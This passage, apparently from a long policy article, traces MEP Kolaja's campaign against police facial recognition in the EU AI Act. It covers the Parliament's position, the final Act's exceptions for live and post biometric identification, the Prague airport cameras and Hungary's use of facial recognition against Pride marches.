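In June, Kolaja talked about emotion recognition, which he called "completely pseudo-scientific", and social scoring in China, and said he was glad that the Act would ban "such unethical and dangerous practices". He did not mention facial recognition. Breyer covered facial surveillance in the next paragraph of the European Pirates release and called the vote "a historic success for the civil rights movement".

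The best-known Pirate statements about that vote are Breyer's. Kolaja's own verdict on the facial recognition rules is a few words from May, which are only about live use. This is not evidence that he had lost interest in the ban, because Breyer led the Greens/EFA campaign on biometric surveillance, and a party that puts several politicians in one press release has good reason to give each a different subject.

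Neither man's statement mentions that the police could still search recordings. In May the Pirates even announced that the committees had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance". That claim is defensible if the term excludes targeted searches, but it is not true by the standard of Kolaja's demand, which was to ban retrospective identification as well.

He seems to have been willing to accept partial success in other areas too. In 2022 he co-signed an amendment to ban software that monitors minors for cheating during exams. In May 2023 he said he was happy to have got exam monitoring classed as high-risk.

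### Searches the Parliament would still have allowed

How far short of Kolaja's demand the position fell depends on what counts as a "serious" crime. For this the Parliament referred to Article 83(1) of the EU's main working treaty, which lists crimes with a cross-border dimension:

- terrorism;
- human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of women and children;
- drug and arms trafficking;
- money laundering, corruption and the counterfeiting of means of payment;
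- computer crime;
- organised crime.

The list is odd for this purpose. Read literally, it would have allowed the police to search for someone suspected of paying a bribe but not for someone suspected of an ordinary murder, since murder is not on it. It would also have prevented them from using old footage to look for a child who had simply got lost, because no crime would have taken place.

The Parliament's text would have prohibited the search in the earlier example of the unannounced protest, since failing to notify the city is not on the list. It would also have stopped a supermarket from running recordings through facial recognition to find a shoplifter. But detectives with a court's permission could have searched a month of station footage for a suspected drug trafficker. Kolaja wanted to prohibit that kind of search too.

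This exception was narrower in one respect than the Commission's exceptions for live use, because the police would have needed permission first even in urgent cases. Any permitted system would also have counted as high-risk. According to eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, its users would have needed competent, trained people to supervise it and regular checks of its robustness and cybersecurity.

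These conditions could have changed police practice considerably. Breyer cites the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, which says French police used facial recognition 1,600 times a day in 2021, mostly to compare pictures with a police database. That is more than 580,000 searches a year. Not all of them would have involved footage of public spaces, but courts could hardly have examined even a tenth of them individually.

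Like the others, this exception relied on the courts, which Kolaja saw as a weakness. A government with obedient judges could have described its opponents as an organised crime group and searched old footage for the people they met. Such a search would have needed stored recordings but no special cameras, and its target might never have heard about it. However, the police would have had to name a specific crime that had already happened, which would have made it harder to search for critics in general. For Kolaja's purposes, the Parliament's text was a large improvement on the Commission's, but its most serious gap was in countries like Hungary, which worried him most.

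The Parliament's ban also covered only the use of live RBI, so European companies could have continued to make such systems for customers abroad. Lagodinsky's amendment would have banned developing and selling them as well.

This was only a negotiating position, and the Parliament still had to agree on a text with the national governments in the trilogue, the closed talks that also include the Commission. Euronews' *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), an opinion piece from that November, cited media reports that the Parliament was already considering "narrow" exceptions for live recognition. It warned that Serbia, which is not an EU member, had twice used the exceptions in the Commission's draft to try to legalise thousands of cameras with Huawei's facial recognition.

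## Whether the final Act bans or legalises police facial recognition

Under the final Act, police may not use live remote biometric identification in public unless their country has passed a law allowing it for one of three purposes. They may search recordings under looser conditions. Kolaja called this legalisation, while the Parliament's negotiators presented it as a ban with narrow exceptions.

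### What the governments won in December 2023

The national governments had entered the trilogue wanting to keep exceptions for live police use and to exclude national security from the Act, and they won both points. The Parliament also gave up its ban on live use by shops and other private operators, and accepted a list of conditions in place of its near-total ban on searching recordings.

According to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), Austria put on record that it considered the exceptions "too far-reaching". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, was one of the Parliament's shadow rapporteurs. Table.Media's *AI Act: The hard-fought compromise is at risk* (2024) reported that she found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish government, which represented the Council in the talks, had made the written text depart from the agreement on crucial points.

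### Live identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans live RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except where it is strictly necessary for:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- the prevention of a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a present or foreseeable terrorist attack;
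- locating or identifying a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The final Act keeps the Commission's 2021 exceptions but changes their limits. It lists 16 categories of crime instead of 32 and raises the sentence threshold from three years to four. But it also lets the police look for any missing person, not only potential victims of crime.

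The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. It does not include fraud or burglary. The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence, so a listed crime punishable by anything from a fine to five years in prison would qualify. EDRi's guide mistakenly describes the threshold as a minimum sentence of four years, which would exclude far more cases.

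An exception does not by itself allow the police to switch on a camera. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the Act and the Commission's 2025 guidelines, describes several further steps:

1. The country passes a law stating which exceptions and crimes it accepts. It may accept fewer than the Act allows, or none.
2. The police assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
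3. A court or an independent administrative authority approves each use.
4. Two trained people separately check a match before anyone acts on it. National law can waive this double check for the police if it considers it disproportionate.
5. The police report each use to the data protection authority and the authority that supervises the AI market.

In an emergency, the police may start using facial recognition before requesting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Solarczyk Krausová explains in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice* that if the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete everything they have gathered.

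It is less clear how many people the police may look for at once. The Act allows live RBI only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law whom EDRi cites, takes "confirm" to mean that the police must already know who they are looking for. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes a single-target rule, with an exception for terrorist threats. Both readings are hard to reconcile with a watchlist of hundreds of people.

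### Searches of recordings

Article 26(10) contains the separate rules for post RBI in criminal investigations:

| | Live RBI by police | Post RBI by police |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as high-risk |
| Crimes | 16 categories, maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | Before use; in emergencies, request within 24 hours | Before use or within 48 hours; none for the first identification of a suspect |
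| National law | Required | Not required, but countries may set stricter rules |
| Start date in the Act as adopted | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

The exemption from approval covers a very common kind of search, in which detectives have a robber's face on camera but no name. They can run the face through a database without asking a court, provided that verifiable facts link it to the robbery. They need approval to search other footage for someone they already suspect.

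The Act prohibits untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, the threat of a crime or a particular missing person. This limits what Kolaja and his colleagues had called a "time machine", but police can still use it for minor offences.

EDRi argued that post RBI was effectively banned until each country had updated its laws. That is doubtful because Article 26(10), unlike Article 5, does not make the use of post RBI conditional on a national law. Until Article 26(10) applies, only existing rules such as data protection law limit it.

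The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would extend that period by delaying the rules for this kind of high-risk system, including Article 26(10), until 2 December 2027 at the latest. It would not change the start date of the ban on live use.

### What Kolaja and Breyer said in 2024

The lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024. In European Pirates' *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024), Kolaja said governments had "managed to cripple the AI Act" despite the Parliament's good position, and that promising legislation had "gone awry at the last minute". Hahn's complaint suggests Kolaja was not alone in this impression.

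On 13 March, the day of the final vote, he went further in a joint press release with Patrick Breyer. He said the governments had "inserted a section" that in effect created a legal framework for widespread snooping with biometric cameras. He argued that the Act should have banned "such an Orwellian tool, but instead it explicitly legalises it". He welcomed the rules he had negotiated for software that monitors online exams, and in February he had also praised the ban on social scoring. But he concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives".

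The Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to the press release, the Pirates planned to vote against it. There were only four Pirate MEPs, so most of the votes against it came from other members.

The word "inserted" is unfair to the governments, because they were restoring exceptions from the Commission's first draft, with tighter limits on which crimes qualified and more procedural requirements. Kolaja was comparing the result with the Parliament's position, and by that standard it was a clear defeat.

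Breyer made more specific predictions. He said that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, and that this could put any public space in Europe under permanent surveillance. The law does not allow this, because each use must be limited in time and place. EDRi, which also dislikes the exceptions, reads them as forbidding the police to scan a city centre just in case a suspect turns up. But Breyer's point also concerns how authorities would apply the limits, and the Prague airport decision gives him some support on that.

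He also warned of biometric identification on recordings "even for petty offences". He is right about minor crimes, because Article 26(10) does not require an offence to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Offences that national law treats as less than criminal are harder to classify, and this became important in Hungary.

### What "legalises" could mean

The Act does not legalise police facial recognition in the sense of giving the police a legal basis for scanning faces. Recital 38 states that the Act is not intended to provide the legal basis for police processing of personal data, and live use stays banned in any country that does not pass a law allowing it. EDRi advises campaigners that preventing such a law would be enough to keep live police use illegal.

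Kolaja's word could also mean that the Act leaves existing practice lawful. That criticism is largely right for recordings but wrong for live use, because police who had relied on general powers needed a specific law from February 2025.

The charge is most convincing as a political claim. EDRi wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and that the Act took a step towards legalising it. A government that wants to use it can now copy the three purposes into national law and tell its parliament that the EU has approved them. Breyer called this an "instruction manual".

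Legal commentators are similarly divided. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that the Act failed to ban live RBI effectively and still allows broad use. Solarczyk Krausová, whose paper the Czech interior ministry funded, calls live use an exceptional measure that police cannot treat as a standard surveillance tool. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the overlapping requirements to leave very little room for live use. The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly in its guidelines, as its example of the police van outside the football stadium shows.

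Much depends on what a court accepts as a targeted search. A narrow purpose limits surveillance only if the permission is narrow too.

### Prague airport

From 2018, police at Prague's Václav Havel Airport compared passengers' faces with a database of wanted and missing people, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. The Czech digital-rights group Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe) objected in 2021 that no law specifically allowed this. It later complained to the data protection authority. The authority's inspection took almost four years and confirmed a violation, but the cameras kept running.

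They also ran for six months after the Act's ban took effect. In January 2025, less than a month before the ban, the government's security council was still dealing with a project to extend the system's coverage (Bezpečnostní rada státu, *Usnesení Bezpečnostní rady státu ze dne 7. ledna 2025 č. 8*, 2025).

The police switched the system off in August 2025, after four years of data protection proceedings had failed to stop it. IuRe credits the Act, and the police's explanation supports this. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* reports that they cited changes to Czech law, made in line with the Act, that required a judge's approval.

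But the Czech interior ministry had also drafted a law to allow the cameras. Trojánek, writing for IuRe, says the ministry did not limit the bill to airports until civil society objected. Reclaim Your Face criticised another part of the bill, under which a court could authorise searches for entire "predefined categories of persons" instead of deciding on each person.

In December 2025 the system's administrator applied to the High Court in Prague for permission. The court granted it by the end of the year, and danovky.cz calls the decision the first practical application of Article 5. According to epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), the request covered the area behind the security or border checks and selected places in the arrival and departure halls. The published accounts describe these conditions:

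- The system has no connection to the internet.
- A small number of authorised staff can see the results, and trained employees have to verify each match.
- The cameras cover busy points but not areas for resting or shopping.
- The system keeps data for 90 days, and access requires a reasoned request.
- The permission expires, after which the administrator has to apply again and the court will consider the system's effects.

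Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that the permit lasts at most 12 months, while according to epravo.cz the exact period is secret.

The court reasoned that the system detects particular people instead of recognising everyone, and that more physical checks would be more intrusive. The system does send alerts only about particular people, but it scans everyone. The permission also looks very different from the single-target search that the Future of Privacy Forum describes. It covers a whole police database, possibly for a year, and the administrator can ask for another.

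The court called the time limit a key safeguard against permanent and routine use, but whether it works will be hard to judge until the first renewal. According to Expats.cz, Judge Roman Horáček also noted that the system's mere presence could deter crime, though deterring crime in general is not one of the Act's three purposes.

The cameras were running again by May 2026, IuRe reported in EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club's plan to install facial recognition* (2026). This is a strong example for Kolaja's criticism from his own country, because the police had used the system without a sufficient legal basis and now had a national law and a court's permission, both modelled on the Act's exceptions. The ban he wanted would have ruled this out. However, passengers were better protected than before 2025, since using the system now required a judge's approval and was subject to an expiry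 date and limits on which areas the cameras could cover.

The airport system had not spread to other public spaces in the Czech Republic by then. After football fans stormed the pitch on 9 May 2026, the president of Slavia Prague wanted to switch on facial recognition at the club's stadium and pay any fines. He gave up after a meeting at the data protection authority and named the AI Act as the main obstacle. However, the Act's ban does not apply to a private club, and data protection law was the more obvious problem. Several politicians in the Czech government nevertheless want a law that would permit or even require such cameras.

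### Hungary and the Pride marches

Hungary's parliament changed three laws within 24 hours in March 2025. The changes let the police ban events that show homosexuality or gender change to minors. The maximum fine for attending a banned event is €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The changes also let the police use facial recognition for every petty offence. Before, the police could use it only for petty offences punishable by detention, according to EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

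According to Euronews (2025), a state institute has collected facial data from identity cards and driving licences since 2015 and searches its database when the police ask. An officer could photograph a marcher, send in the picture and receive a name without using live facial recognition on the street.

Four organisations, including EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), argue in ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that using the system in this way breaks the Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Whether it breaks the Act depends partly on timing. If the police identify people during the march, this may count as live RBI. None of the exceptions would then apply, because attending a banned march is not a listed offence and carries only a fine.

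If the police wait until everyone has gone home, the search is post RBI, which the AI Act's ban does not cover. Article 26(10) requires a link to a criminal offence, and it is debatable whether a petty offence under Hungarian law counts as one. The article also did not yet apply in 2025. The Charter and data protection law could still have made the search illegal.

The Hungarian case is therefore stronger evidence for Kolaja's demand that the ban cover recordings than for his criticism of the exceptions for live use. The government made participation in a march an offence and extended an existing search system to that offence, without relying on those exceptions. This is close to the abuse he had warned about.

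It is unclear how much the police used the new power. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, but the vans' presence does not show that the police identified anyone. An estimated quarter of a million people joined the Budapest march despite the ban, and the police did not intervene. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), prosecutors charged the mayor of Budapest in January 2026 and the organiser of the Pécs march in February.

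Hungarian rights groups asked the European Commission in March 2025 to open an infringement procedure, and more than 40 organisations later urged it to investigate. A year on, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as unchallenged. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a provision of the child protection law underlying the assembly ban, but that provision concerned what minors may see, not facial recognition.

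Péter Magyar's government took office in May 2026. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported on 18 June that the restrictions were still in force, although the police had accepted that month's Pride march. Six organisations asked the government to restore the old facial recognition law and then consult the public on which offences justify the technology.

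The march took place without restrictions. *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026) reports that the proceedings against the organisers of the 2025 Budapest march had been dropped. On 13 October parliament amended the child protection law by 139 votes to 51 (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The facial recognition rule is in a separate law, and Robson does not mention it among the changes.
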